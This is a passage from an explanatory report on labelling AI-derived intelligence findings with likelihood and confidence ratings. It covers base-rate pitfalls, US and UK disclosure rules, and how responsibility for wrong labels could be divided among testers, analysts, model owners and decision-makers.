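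Consistency belongs in the label because models often get worse over time. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models did so as new data drifted away from their training data. People who run influence campaigns also change their methods to avoid detection, which probably speeds up the decline.

Analysts can often avoid much of this uncertainty by checking a random sample of flags by hand. If 32 out of 100 are correct, then probably between 23% and 41% of the remaining flags are correct, regardless of the developer's test results.

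A label for an account flagged in the general screening could state probability and confidence separately: "This account is unlikely (about 30%) to belong to the campaign. We have low confidence in this estimate because nobody has counted campaign accounts among ordinary users. Checking 100 flagged accounts would take two days and could change this estimate." An official can read that in about 15 seconds and choose whether to decide now or wait two days for the check.

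### Warnings of rare events

Base rates are lowest for the events governments most want warning of, such as coups and invasions. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could yet reliably predict geopolitical crises. Crises are rare, the data on them are patchy, and they can depend on one person's decision, as when a fruit seller set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. The paper recommended that analysts compare the outputs of several models and treat them as data points, not as finished intelligence.

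More capable models may make fewer errors, but base rates will still be low. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a coup in any month, and a warning system has the same error rates as the classifier. After an alert, the chance of a coup is only about 8%. The system would have to cut its false alarms from 10% to 0.3% of months without a coup for its alerts to be right 75% of the time.

On the American scale, a coup after such an alert is "very unlikely". That sounds reassuring, but the risk has risen eightfold and may well justify action. If moving embassy staff out costs a twentieth as much as being caught unprepared, it is worth doing at any probability above 5%. A warning label should therefore give both the usual rate and the new one, as in "about 8%, up from 1%".

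The second rating matters here too, because there are few past events for measuring a system's error rates. A system that caught nine of the last ten coups might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A single success is even weaker evidence. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention that the company Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A buyer would also need to know how often the same system had predicted invasions that never happened.

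### One rating or layers of detail?

A single rating is quick to read and hard to miss, but like a GRADE rating, it doesn't show the reasons behind it. A rating of "moderate" could describe a model that did well in tests but has been erratic in use, or one that is steady but mediocre.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting AI findings in layers. The assessment itself should always make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and details of the model's performance and limits should be available on request, perhaps in an annex. Officials should also be able to attend a short expert briefing before high-stakes meetings. The researchers point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when, according to evidence at the public inquiry, then prime minister Boris Johnson struggled to understand scientific terms, statistics and graphs.

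Many people never look at optional detail. In the experiment on intelligence terms described earlier, fewer than half of the people with a link to the official scale clicked on it. Anything that could change the decision therefore belongs in the top layer: the probability, the confidence rating, the main reason for that rating and what might change it. The annex can hold the model's version, its cut-off and its test results.

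Too much detail can also distort decisions. One interviewee warned that describing a particular tool at length could lead officials to give it too much weight and neglect other sources. A briefing before the meeting may be safer than a technical discussion during it, because in the exercise technical discussion easily excluded people who knew less about AI.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to need less assurance as AI becomes part of daily life. That would not necessarily be good, because using a chatbot every day teaches an official nothing about the error rates of a classifier that searches for foreign influence. Familiarity could lead officials who doubted AI too much to trust it too much.

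### What governments have published since

The Turing Institute study recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, write guidance on AI. The guidance would include standard terms for AI's limitations and specify when an assessment should mention AI. Participants generally thought that most final assessments would only need to mention that AI had played a part. For minor uses, such as checking one source against another, even that could be clutter.

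No such British guidance appears to be public, although agencies may have classified rules. The common standards that the UK government published in March 2025, eleven months after the study, do not mention AI. They still apply to assessments that use it, so analysts must use the yardstick and a sound method for rating confidence. Analysts should also record their methods, but they do not have to tell the reader about them.

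American intelligence agencies have stricter public rules on disclosure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025. The directive requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or security prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must also design and use AI so that staff can follow the existing analytic standards, including the rules on likelihood and confidence. The directive adds no separate scale for AI. It also largely exempts free public tools that the agencies have not modified, although these can introduce false claims as easily as secret systems can.

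A watermark shows that AI was involved but not how far to trust the result. If American officials react as the British ones did in the exercise, the label could make them more wary of both good and bad findings.

The agencies' rules on citing sources go further. In December 2024, ODNI updated its standard for open-source intelligence (intelligence from public and commercial information). Federal News Network reported that the standard covers both classification models and generative AI. According to Pangea Research, analysts must cite an AI tool as a source, in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. For a face recognition match, Pangea Research advises giving the system's accuracy rate, its confidence score and the database it searched. These details would help, but an accuracy rate can badly mislead a reader who does not know the base rate, as the example of the two account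 searches shows.

GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* quotes Jason Barrett, the senior official for open-source intelligence, calling the standard "the first of several updates" to the guidance. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that, even with the AI directive, agencies should still build uncertainty ratings into dashboards and other graphics, because high-quality visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports.

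In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing. Neither account describes how the CIA labelled the report or rated confidence in it.

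Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements and compare drafts with the analytic standards. If the same model does both jobs, the comparison is not an independent check, because a model that writes "very likely" when it drafts a judgement will probably accept the term when it reviews it.

### Who answers for a wrong label?

Under the US directive, intelligence staff, not AI systems, remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and staff must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Hughes and colleagues reach a similar view for Britain, where the organisation producing an assessment would remain responsible for evaluating the model's error rates and accounting for its limits.

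*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) proposes that the American analytic standards require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. An AI summary might state only that he drove "evasively", and an analyst who copied that word would present the model's interpretation as an observed fact. McMahon therefore wants AI tools to quote and cite the original report, and to separate facts from assumptions and judgements.

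But an analyst cannot be responsible for everything. McMahon points out that an analyst may not know that AI produced the material she is working from. The West Ham claim shows the risk, since the chief constable at first denied that his force used AI. Even an analyst who does know can rarely test a model's error rates herself. If she alone is to blame for a wrong label, the people who could have prevented it have little reason to try.

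It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to who can check each part:

| What might be wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The error rates from the original tests | The team that tested the model |
| Using the model on unsuitable material | The organisation that approved that use |
| The base rate, the likelihood term or the confidence rating | The analyst who signs the assessment |
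| A rating that is out of date because the model or the material has changed | The model's owner within the agency |
| Acting on a finding that the label marked as doubtful | The official who made the decision |

Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme that sets minimum requirements for AI systems, with each organisation approving a system for a specific problem. When they wrote, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems. Approval for a specific problem matters more for labels than accreditation does, because an accredited classifier can still produce flags that are right only 32% of the time.

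In the United States, the ODNI directive requires agencies to register their models, audit them periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. According to the copy on PolicyRisk, a US law also requires minimum standards for evaluating models, including performance goals and rules on when to retrain or retire them.

To hold anyone responsible for a label, an agency also has to establish that the label was wrong, and one false finding is rarely enough to do that. The American range for "very likely" starts at 80%, so up to a fifth of findings with that label should turn out false. But if each of 50 such findings had an 80% chance of being right, 33 or fewer would prove right by chance only about 1% of the time. To check for this, the agency must record each label with the model's version, the cut-off, the assumed base rate and the eventual outcome. It could also use those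 records to tell whether the error came from the model or from the analyst's assumptions.

When AI writes a report without human involvement, no analyst has chosen its likelihood terms. The agency would need to name someone to approve those terms before the report goes out, and give that person the time and data to check and change them. Otherwise, the approval would mislead officials into thinking the terms had been checked.
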